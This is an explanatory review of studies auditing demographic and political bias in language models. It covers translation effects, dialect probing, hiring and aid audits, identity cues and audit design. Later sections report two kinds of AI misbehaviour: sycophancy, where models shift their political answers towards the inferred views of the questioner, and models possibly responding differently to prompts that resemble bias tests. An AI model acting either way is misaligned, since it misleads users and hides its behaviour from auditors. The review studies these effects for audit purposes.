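| Language, including its interaction with topic | 62% | 7.4% |
| Topic | 26% | 3.1% |
| Model | 12% | 1.4% |
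| Differences between passages in the same combination | – | 88% |

Language thus explained about five times as much of the variation as the choice of model, but both explained little compared with the differences between passages that shared the same combination of topic, language and model. Those differences were just as large at temperature 0, so random sampling did not cause them. The ten neutral prompts in each combination differed in content as well as wording. One might request a news article about how to limit climate change and another a report about its economic side. The researchers estimate that the prompts can account for at most 45% of the variation within combinations.

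The effect of language depended almost entirely on the topic, so no language made the models more conservative or more progressive on every topic. The pattern was similar across models, and the average of ten models predicted the eleventh model's pattern with a correlation of 0.61 (1 would be a perfect match). Switching to another model is therefore unlikely to remove the effect.

The effect may partly come from the translation, since the researchers used only one set of translated phrases, which Claude Opus 4.7 produced. Within a language, swapping near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" moved the neutral point by 0.16 units. That is nearly twice as much as changing the model (0.09) and more than half as much as changing the language (0.28), so another translator's word choices could have changed the results noticeably.

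### Biases that survived translation

Two other studies found patterns that held across languages. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies into about 1,000 sentences for each task. In one sentence, X publishes an ambitious plan, but its funding claims collapse when partners try to verify them, so the right label is "not credible" whichever name replaces X. The researchers tested 16 open-weight models in English, Chinese and Russian, using four prompt set-ups that either included worked examples or didn't, and used either words or numbers as labels.

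In all three languages and all four set-ups, the models favoured left-wing and centrist politicians over right-wing ones, and Western countries over poorer ones. The size of the bias varied much more between languages than between set-ups. The average bias was 0.203 in English, 0.085 in Chinese and 0.088 in Russian. Adding worked examples raised it from 0.074 to 0.092, and replacing words with numbers raised it from 0.076 to 0.088. Prompts in a country's own language did not raise that country's scores. Russian names and organisations scored slightly lower in Russian than in English.

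The method contributes to this stability. For every sentence, Elbouanani and colleagues subtract the average score of all names from each name's score and divide by the standard deviation, so if a prompt makes the model harsher towards everyone, the bias scores stay the same. Averaging over 1,000 sentences also removes much of the effect of any one phrasing. They concede that small changes in phrasing can still affect their scores.

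*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between scores and rankings. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the residents of China's 34 provincial-level regions from 1 to 5 on four warmth traits and four competence traits. The models tended to rate people from regions with larger economies as more competent and slightly less warm.

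When the researchers repeated the ratings in English, the correlation between the Chinese and English rankings of the regions was at least 0.75 for every model. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, it was above 0.90 for competence. GLM-5.2 gave lower ratings in English, by 0.47 points for warmth and 0.74 for competence, but its rankings in the two languages still correlated at 0.75 and 0.83. Its average rating of Chinese people therefore depends on the language of the prompt, but the order in which it ranks the regions hardly does. The researchers also had the models choose between candidates from different regions, but only in Chinese, so it is not known whether those choices would hold in other languages.

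These results are compatible with those of Amayuelas and colleagues. A shift in the neutral point changes the measured result directly. The other two studies compare names or regions under the same prompt, so a shift that affects all of them equally cancels out. The claim that a model favours left-wing politicians over right-wing ones is therefore more likely to hold under a different prompt than the claim that it is 0.3 units left of centre.

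### Can an inconsistent model be biased?

In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), Jared Moore, then a computer science doctoral candidate at Stanford, argues that we cannot call a model biased if its answers change when someone rephrases or translates the question. Moore reasons that a biased person will "act somewhat similarly in a variety of circumstances", and that nobody had established that language models do.

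Moore and colleagues tested how consistently models answer, using 8,000 questions on 300 topics, including paraphrases, related questions and translations into Chinese, German and Japanese. Large models such as GPT-4 were mostly consistent, sometimes more so than people. They were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. The researchers concluded that we should not ascribe values to the models on controversial topics. By the same standard, the models could fairly be called biased on other topics, where their answers are consistent.

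A model can change many of its answers when a researcher rewords the question and still favour the same group under every wording, so changes in single answers don't show that the overall pattern is unstable. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives different results in almost half of all pairs of tosses, but is still biased. To find out whether a model's bias is stable, the researcher has to repeat the whole audit with several wordings and compare the gaps. Suppose two models produce these gaps in favour of group A, in percentage points.

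| Wording | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2.4 | −4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −2 |
| Average | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 95% interval for the average | 1.0 to 3.4 | −4.5 to 8.9 |

Moore's objection holds for model Y, whose average could easily be due to the choice of wordings, but not for model X, which favours A under every wording. The entity-based audit resembles model X, since the direction of the bias never changed. Mistral 7B is closer to model Y, because its position relative to the other models depended on the answer format.

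Even for model Y, the objection only rules out a general claim about the model. An employer who screens every applicant with wording 1 will still put group B at a 9-point disadvantage, even though wording 2 would have favoured that group. The objection is stronger against the claim that a chatbot "is" left-wing, because its users phrase their questions in many different ways.

Testing several wordings does not have to require more answers. Gan and colleagues used the model answers they had stored to simulate audits with 200 answers per model, and compared the results with the average over 360 prompts. Audits that used a single prompt for all 200 statements differed from that average by a mean of 10.6 points and put 21% of model pairs in the wrong order. Audits that drew a random mix of prompts and statements differed by 1.9 points and put 5% of pairs in the wrong order. The 360 prompts varied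 in task, tone and the role they assigned to the model as well as in wording, so the error from using a single wording alone would probably be smaller.

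## The task given and the cue that signals a group

Audits differ in the task they give the model, such as scoring one applicant or ranking several, and in how they signal which group a person belongs to. These choices can reverse a finding. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites an audit in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred women when choosing from a group of candidates, but suggested lower salaries for women when assessing each candidate alone.

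### Rating and ranking

Lukk tested whether the format of the task could explain such contradictions. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, read requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. They rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several by priority, or divided $10,000 among them. The claimants' names signalled race and gender.

When the models rated requests one at a time, Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants scored 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05 points higher than White claimants. When the models ranked requests, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than White claimants on average. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places lower, though this difference could be due to chance, and Black claimants did about as well as White claimants. The direction of the gap clearly reversed only for Asian claimants, and all the gaps were small. The reason for the hardship mattered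 much more. When dividing the money, the models gave $469 more to people whose problem had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people who had caused it themselves, for instance by quitting a job.

When the requests in a prompt were identical except for the names, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. Lukk then disguised the test by giving each claimant a different story and balancing the stories across races. Equal splits fell to 2%, and the average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Some of this rise may be noise, because Lukk averaged the gaps ignoring their direction, so random differences add up instead of cancelling out.

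### The same message in two dialects

Comparing people side by side can also enlarge a bias without reversing it. Much of the evidence comes from dialect, which researchers study with a method called matched-guise probing. In the original version, from sociolinguistics, listeners judge a speaker's character from recordings in different dialects or languages. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted it to language models. They put a text in either African American English or Standard American English into prompts such as "A person who says [text] is" and compared the probabilities of the words that could come next. For each trait, such as "lazy", the association is

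association = average of ln(p(trait after the African American English text) ÷ p(trait after the standard text)).

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after the first text and 0.01 after the second, that pair contributes ln(0.02/0.01) ≈ 0.69 to the average. A positive average means the model associates the trait more with African American English.

When the researchers named the race directly, with prompts such as "A person who is black is", GPT-4 and other models of the time gave mostly favourable descriptions. In the dialect test, the same models produced negative traits and suggested less prestigious jobs. Training on human feedback seemed to widen the difference between the results of the two tests. Newer models have replaced those in the study, but researchers still use the method.

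In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The two tweets in each pair had the same meaning but differed in dialect. The study compared the ratings the models gave when they saw the tweets one at a time with those they gave when they saw them side by side.

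When rating tweets one at a time, all three models tended to give the standard version higher scores for positive traits and lower scores for negative ones. When DeepSeek-V3 rated the versions side by side, its Cohen's d was 52% larger on average and exceeded 0.5 for every trait except determination. The gaps also grew for most traits in the other two models. But comparison did not consistently enlarge the bias in further versions of Llama, so the paper's title is too general.

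The researchers calculated d by dividing by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, so these values are not comparable with most others. In the earlier example of five applicants who each lost one point, that standard deviation is zero, so d would be infinite instead of 0.2. A 52% rise in d could therefore mean a larger gap, a more consistent one, or both. The average difference in points within a pair also rose, so at least part of the rise in d came from a larger gap.

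In the side-by-side format, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini showed even more bias when the prompt stated which dialect each tweet was in. Kondapally and colleagues (2026) see a conflict with Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models gave kinder descriptions when the prompt named a race. But the labels work differently, because the 2024 prompts named a race without supplying any text, while the 2026 prompts named a dialect and also showed the tweet.

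Training against bias in one format did not carry over to the other. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same score when it rated them one at a time. In that format, the training reduced d for half of the traits. When the model saw both versions side by side, the training reduced d for four traits and increased it for eight.

Dialect bias persisted in models that had gone through safety training, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B date from 2024, and the study included none of the leading models of 2026. The models also only rated tweets and made no decisions about the people who wrote them.

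### Associations and forced choices

A model can pass standard bias tests and still follow stereotypes on other tasks. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 the BBQ questions that offer no clue to the answer. It correctly declined to choose a person in 98% of them. They then gave two new tests, covering 21 stereotypes, to GPT-4 and seven other models from 2023 and 2024.

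In the association test, the model receives a list of words and writes one of two names next to each. With the names Julia and Ben and words about weddings and offices, the score is

bias = share of Julia's words that are about weddings + share of Ben's words that are about offices − 1.

Suppose the model assigns six wedding words and two office words to Julia, and one wedding word and five office words to Ben. The score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1 = 0.58, where 0 means no association and 1 means a complete match with the stereotype. When GPT-4 had to write "black" or "white" next to 16 words, it wrote "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, which is a score of 1.

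The choice test measures bias in decisions instead of associations. For example, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Across the eight models, the choices were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 showed less bias when it answered yes or no about one person at a time. It approved of women studying science in 91% of cases and of women studying humanities in 100%.

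GPT-4's word associations partly predicted its choices. An association score one point higher went with 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory choice. However, GPT-4 completed both tests in the same prompt, so its associations may have influenced the choice that followed. The choice test also shows how a model chooses when it has little information besides the group, so it may overstate the effect on applicants with real qualifications.

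### Hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The main part of the study compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's, in each field and in three formats: ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of these 36 comparisons remained significant after correction.

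The null result is strongest for yes-or-no decisions in hiring. The models accepted 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to 0.2). This interval rules out the 2.2-point gap from the invented hiring audit, at least for these prompts and profiles. But the study used only 12 résumés and a temperature of 0, which can hide small differences in probability. A set with more borderline résumés might have produced a larger gap.

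The results for ratings are less clear. Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, about half the advantage that Lukk found. Both intervals exclude zero before the correction for multiple comparisons, so a small advantage may be real. In triage, the difference was only 0.003 points.

For rankings, the main question is whether the test could have detected a gap as small as Lukk's. Vohra and Ravikiran added gaps of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. The table gives the results in standard deviations.

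| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates rise with the planted gaps, so the method works in principle. But the intervals for the two smallest gaps include zero, so the method could miss a real bias of that size. Lukk's ranking penalty of 0.067 places is about 0.06 standard deviations, well below the 0.25 that the analysis could reliably detect.

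The researchers therefore collected many more rankings in hiring. These rule out a gap between Black and White names of more than about 0.05 places in either direction. However, Lukk had found the 0.067-place penalty for Asian claimants and none for Black ones. A penalty of that size for Asian applicants remains possible, as does one for any group in lending or triage. The models could also give tied ranks, which may have removed a bias that a forced order would reveal.

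When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's original aid requests on the five newer models, both effects pointed in the same direction as before, but both intervals included zero. This result neither confirms nor refutes Lukk's reversal for charitable aid, and there is no good evidence that the reversal extends to other fields.

The order of the list mattered about as much as the names. Candidates at the top gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic effect, though the difference is too uncertain to establish which effect is larger. An audit can cancel the order effect by putting each group first equally often, but the effect would remain for an employer who always lists applicants alphabetically.

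The study also helps to explain Lukk's equal splits. The five models gave tied ranks to otherwise identical profiles every time, even when the only difference was a hobby or neighbourhood. Models may recognise a prompt with identical requests as a bias test, but their equal treatment of identical cases is not specific to race or gender. It also gives little information about how a model treats applicants whose qualifications differ.

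### Names, labels, dialects and earlier conversations

All of these hiring results depend on names as the identity cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other cues lead to the same conclusion. The researchers used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B for advice on health, salaries or the law. The prompts signalled race or gender with a first name, an explicit label or an earlier conversation. For race, the researchers also translated prompts into African American English, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". They chose questions whose right answer does not depend on the user's race or gender.

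The researchers determined which group most cues favoured in each of the nine combinations of model and task. A single cue gave the opposite result in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. In eight of the nine combinations, for both race and gender, at least two cues gave opposite results with intervals that did not overlap. Dialect went against the majority in six of the nine combinations for race, while names rarely did. But the majority is not necessarily right, and names and earlier conversations mostly produced very small gaps.

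One reason for the disagreement is that some cues are much clearer than others. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, with "Unknown" as an option. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 identified users as Black when the prompt contained a cue for a Black user.

| Cue | Identified as Black |
|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.3% |
| First name (three lists) | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| African American English | 9.7% |
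| Earlier conversation | under 2% |

An audit that uses names may therefore find no bias partly because the model often doesn't clearly link the name to a race. The model's guesses about race are only a rough guide, since a name can influence an answer even if the model would answer "Unknown" when asked about race.

Cues also carry information besides the user's group. Dialect changes grammar and sentence length, and an earlier conversation adds topics. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. It may have responded to the wording without any link to race. The effect on someone who writes in African American English is the same either way. But a Black user who writes in standard English might not experience it, so the result would not support a claim about Black users in general.

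Naming a group and writing in its dialect can have opposite effects. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open-weight models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but refused almost none when the request was in African American English.

### Place, time, audience and employer

Context can change a result even when the task and the cue stay the same. *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) added a place, a year, a style of conversation and an audience to stereotype questions from the older StereoSet. Thirteen models chose which of three options "most people would consider typical".

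Setting the scene in 1990 instead of 2030 increased the share of stereotyped answers. In a detailed test of six models on 50 questions, the increase was 3 to 9 percentage points, though it was statistically significant for only four of the models. In a larger test of eight models on 4,229 questions, the increase was 1.5 to 8 points and was significant for all eight. Presenting the statement as gossip increased the share in some models and decreased it in others.

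Describing the audience as unlike the speaker caused the largest shift. On the 50 questions, it raised the share of stereotyped answers by 13 points for DeepSeek v3.2 and 12 points for Grok 4.1, but by only 0.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Grok's effect did not replicate in the larger test, where it was −0.7 points for the same type of question. That test did not include DeepSeek v3.2.

These shifts are weak evidence of prejudice, because the question is about what most people think. A model that gives more stereotyped answers for 1990 may be describing the past accurately. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that their test may measure knowledge of stereotypes.

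Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how context affects models' hiring decisions. The models read résumés and decided whom to interview, and every prompt included an instruction to avoid bias. With short prompts, the racial gap in acceptance rates was close to zero. The researchers then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture. With the description from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points.

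Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. For that test the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected almost everyone, leaving little room for a gap. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same after the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's page, so that language was not the cause.

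Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. An employer who checks the reasons for each decision would miss this bias, but could find it with a paired audit, which compares the decisions on otherwise identical résumés.

Removing names does not solve the problem either. In another test, the researchers replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network. Open-weight models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The gap shrank when the researchers suppressed a pattern in the models' internal activity that they had linked to race in separate data. This suggests that race was at least part of the cause, though the colleges might also differ in prestige.

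### Interviews, salaries and recommendations

The models in that study favoured women for interviews, but a model that selects more women for interviews may still assign them lower salaries. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short recommendation for the same 2,484 résumés. Each model took the role of an ordinary recruiter once and a senior expert once. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions of the résumés. The recommended jobs differed much less, but leaned slightly towards management for men.

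This experiment varied the descriptions as well as the name, using words such as "decisive" in male versions and "empathetic" in female versions to imitate how people often describe men and women. In a smaller experiment with four models, the researchers varied the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns raised the salary in three of the four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one in the senior role. Male descriptions raised it in every case. Much of the original gap therefore came from the descriptions, and the gap would probably be smaller between résumés that differ only in the name.

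### Applying a result to another task

Although one well-supported positive result is enough to disprove the claim that a model treats groups equally on every task, a null result only limits the likely size of a bias under the conditions tested. A different cue or context may still produce a gap. The yes-or-no hiring result makes a gap of 2 points unlikely when the five models are given short prompts and similar résumés. It is much weaker evidence about an employer's long prompt, because Karvonen and Marks found gaps with such prompts that short ones had not revealed. The null result for pain management covers names and stated groups, but not patients who write in dialect.

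Finding bias in one task is a good reason to test related tasks, but the direction of the bias may differ between them. In the choice test by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4 tended to recommend Black candidates for secretarial jobs and White candidates for executive ones. Its successor, GPT-4o, favoured Black applicants for interviews in the tests with realistic context. Predicting the second result from the first would have given the wrong direction, although the change of model may also have contributed to the difference.

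The most relevant evidence comes from a test with the same kind of output, cue and context as the case in question. Suppose an applicant claims that a hiring tool ranks cover letters in African American English too low. The side-by-side ratings of tweets match the cue and the comparison, so they make the claim plausible, but they don't show how many places the applicant lost. The null results for names match the setting but not the cue, so they are weak evidence against the claim. To settle the matter, an auditor would have to give the tool pairs of letters with the same content in both dialects, using the employer's own prompt.

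## Who the model thinks is asking

A hiring audit varies the applicant, but a model's answer may also depend on who sends the prompt. Tonneau and colleagues found that answers depended on the user's race and gender. On political questions, a model may infer the user's party and answer accordingly. Researchers call adapting to the user's views sycophancy.

### Interviewer effects in human surveys

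People also adapt their answers to who is asking. In 2014 and 2015, interviewers for the Afrobarometer survey visited homes in 36 African countries and asked whether men make better political leaders or women should have the same chance of being elected. Sundström and Stockemer (2022), in *Measuring Support for Women's Political Leadership*, compared the answers by the interviewer's gender. Among men, 31.3% strongly supported equal chances when a man interviewed them and 45.8% when a woman did. Among women, the figures were 41.5% and 53.3%. The interviewer's gender made no difference to answers about trust in the president or the state of the economy, so people seem to adjust mainly when a visible trait of the interviewer is relevant to the question.

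Neither set of answers is obviously the true one. Men may hide a prejudice from a woman, or exaggerate it to impress another man. A prompt with no introduction has the same problem, because its wording and format still suggest what kind of person wrote it.

### Three questionnaires and six models

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether political audits have an interviewer effect. They collected 30,990 responses from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and 25 questions from a quiz by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Another 1,540 questions came from Pew's national surveys, which record how Democrats and Republicans answered.

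With no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. Their averages on the Political Compass Test ranged from −1.23 to −0.42 (−2 is furthest left and +2 furthest right). The choice of statements does not explain the left lean, because 36 express right-wing views and only 20 left-wing ones. A respondent who chose "agree" for every statement would score (36 − 20) ÷ 62 = 0.26, slightly right of centre. People who want to please an interviewer also tend to agree with everything they hear, according to *Social desirability bias in qualitative health research*.

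For the Pew surveys, the researchers checked whether each of the model's answers was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. They measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps along the answer scale between the model's answer and the respondents', divided by the largest possible number of steps. Suppose a question has four options, ordered from left to right, and people answer as follows.

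| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Republicans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

If the model picks option 2, its distance from Democrats is (0.50 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2) ÷ 3 = 0.25, and its distance from Republicans is 0.40. If it picks option 3, the distances are 0.45 and 0.27. Moving from option 2 to option 3 therefore makes the answer closer to Republicans than to Democrats, so the share of answers closer to Democrats can change a lot even if most answers move only slightly.

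For the main experiment, Törnberg and Schimmel kept the 500 survey questions on which the parties differ most. They added introductions such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In a follow-up with 30 of the questions, they also asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear.

| Introduction | Answers closer to Democrats | Models said the questioner wanted the Democratic answer |
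|---|---|---|
| None | 70% to 77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14% to 43% | 19% |

The conservative introduction lowered the share of answers closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and left every model closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models moved to the right of centre, while GPT-4o stayed left of centre, moving only from −1.12 to −0.50. Sampling noise cannot explain these shifts, because most answers stayed the same when the researchers ran the survey questions four times, and the average variation under the conservative introduction was about a fifth of the shift.

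### Do models lean left to please the auditor?

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a plain questionnaire already suggests a questioner who wants left-leaning answers, so part of the measured lean comes from the models accommodating that person. They point out that the figure rose only from 75% without an introduction to 87% for a self-described progressive, as one would expect if the models already assumed a progressive questioner. When the models had to describe the questioner, 94% of 353 descriptions named a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

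A ceiling effect would explain that last result more simply. Without an introduction, the models were already closer to Democrats on at least 70% of the questions. The progressive introduction could therefore raise that share by at most 30 percentage points, and it raised it by 10 to 17. Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the conservative introduction had eight times the effect of the progressive one in Wasserstein distance, but this ratio is unstable because it divides by a number close to zero. In the average of four runs, the progressive introduction did not move the models closer to Democrats. Measured by the share of answers, the conservative shift was three or four times as large as the progressive one.

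An earlier German experiment, though on an old model, makes it likely that a ceiling caused much of the asymmetry in the American study. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) presented 418 statements from German election questionnaires to ChatGPT-3.5 and compared its answers with the parties' official positions. When the user claimed to be the Greens' parliamentary leader, agreement with that party rose from 63.5% to 73.0%. When the user claimed to be Friedrich Merz, who led the conservative CDU/CSU group, agreement with the CDU/CSU rose from 54.7% to 63.4%. The left-wing and right-wing introductions thus had similar effects on a measure that left room for answers to move either way.

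Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right under the conservative introduction, with a correlation of 0.80. They consider this a sign of accommodation, since they would expect a model with firm left-wing views to resist. But with only six models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.03 to 0.98. The pattern could also arise simply because the models end at similar positions. If two models start at −1.2 and −0.4 and both end at 0.5, the first moves 1.7 points and the second only 0.9, whatever the reason for the change.

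A model may also be role-playing, taking "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Batzner and colleagues tested this by telling ChatGPT-3.5 either "I am" or "You are" a particular politician. The results were similar. When the politician was Merz, agreement with the CDU/CSU rose to 63.4% with "I am" and to 67.8% with "You are". Researchers therefore cannot tell from the answers alone whether a model is adapting to the user or playing a part.

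But role-play is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Törnberg and Schimmel also tested the introduction "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation studying policy attitudes", which names a conservative think tank but does not invite the model to speak as a conservative. It also moved the answers to the right, though less than the explicit conservative introduction. The researchers accept that some of the larger shift probably comes from models treating the explicit introduction as an instruction.

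The remaining possibility is that the models lean left by default and then adapt to what they learn about the user. The best evidence for this comes from Törnberg and Schimmel, who tested three introductions with no party label on the 30 most partisan questions. The table shows how much each introduction changed the average distance from Democrats, which can range from 0 to 1.

| Introduction | Change in distance from Democrats |
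|---|---|
| Student doing civics homework | −0.008 |
| Retiree filling in a survey | +0.032 |
| Ordinary American answering a survey | +0.035 |
| Progressive Democrat | −0.067 |
| Conservative Republican | +0.469 |

A retiree's introduction produced only 7% of the shift that a conservative's did, much less than we would expect if the models leaned left mainly to please an imagined academic. GPT-5 was more sensitive than the other models. The "ordinary American" introduction moved its answers 22% of the way to those it gave a conservative.

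The models also rated the default questioner's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they assume a left-leaning questioner. The 75% figure may instead arise because a model that favours the Democratic answer names the same answer when asked what the questioner wants.

The evidence therefore fits a real default lean that models adjust strongly to suit whoever seems to be asking. Some of the default lean may itself be accommodation, especially in GPT-5, but the experiment cannot determine how much. Törnberg and Schimmel do not claim that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt. A default score still indicates how a model answers anonymous users, but it's a poor guide to what a self-described conservative will get. Political scores are also harder to compare across successive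 models, since a successor may differ in its lean, its sycophancy or both.

### The user's identity and the user's opinion

Users may reveal their political group, their opinion on an issue, or both. Fu, Meng and colleagues (August 2026) tested the effects of each in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news items, each with evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air quality standards increase investment in renewable energy but raise costs for factories. The prompt added a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion that mentioned no group, both, or neither. Three judging models rated the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

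The next table shows how many points further right a model's comments were with right-leaning cues than with left-leaning ones.

| Model | Identity only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi K2.5's answers moved towards the typical views of the user's group but away from the user's stated opinion. Across all 13 models, those that reacted more to identity tended to react less to opinion (rank correlation −0.76). An audit that tested only stated opinions would therefore miss how strongly Kimi K2.5 reacts to a user's identity.

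When the prompt contained both an identity and an opinion, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. When a user from a group called "Committed Conservatives" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B still moved almost 7 points to the right. Identity also produced fewer visible signs of bias than opinion did. The share of comments that omitted one side's facts rose from 9% to 20% with an identity and to 28% with an opinion.

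Five of the models repeated the test while playing a political role. The role affected their comments' position on the scale, but it explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's cues moved them. The models still adapted to the user while playing a role, which is further evidence that this adaptation is not just role-play.

The identity effects are probably larger than a bare party label would produce. Each cue was a paragraph about the group, and the one for "Faith and Flag Conservatives" mentioned their support for Donald Trump and their preference for military strength over diplomacy. On some topics, the models could therefore repeat views from the prompt instead of inferring them. The prompt also asked for an opinion, which many users never do. In a check of 100 comments, the judging models' ratings correlated at 0.63 with human ratings, so the direction of a large shift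 is more reliable than its exact size.

### Prompts that look like tests

A model may also react to signs that a prompt is a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) studied which pronouns six open-weight models used for people with features such as a moustache or long hair. The study varied whether the prompt contained an instruction, as benchmark prompts usually do, and whether it mentioned gender. One version asked for the "word" that comes to mind when someone mentions the feature, and another asked for the "gendered pronoun".

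To compare two prompts, they added up the changes in the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they", ignoring whether each rose or fell, and divided by 2. Suppose the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with one prompt and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 with another. The result is (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.4, so 40% of the probability has moved to a different pronoun.

For most of the models, the average was about 0.5. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction. Both changes tended to make "they" more likely and "he" less likely, while the results for "she" varied between models. Gao and Kreiss then made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published bias tests. The bias scores changed, and some reversed direction.

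These results do not prove that the models recognised a test. Asking for a gendered pronoun is different from asking for a word, so some of the change may reflect the new question. Gao and Kreiss also see no need to assume that a model is aware of being tested. It may have learned from its training data that texts about gender bias use "they" more often than other texts do.

If a model responds differently to test-like prompts, an audit can miss a bias or measure it with the wrong sign. Suppose a model favours group A by 4 percentage points in ordinary use but treats both groups equally when a prompt resembles a bias test. If three quarters of an audit's prompts resemble one, the audit will measure a gap of only 1 point. If the model instead favours group B by 2 points on those prompts, the audit will measure a gap of 0.5 points in favour of group B (0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.5).

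The equal splits in Lukk's study of aid requests may be an example of such a hidden bias. In the political experiment, the share of answers closer to Democrats changed by no more than 5 points in any model when the user claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI. But if models already treat a plain questionnaire as research, this comparison cannot show how they answer outside a test.

### ChatGPT users before the 2026 midterms

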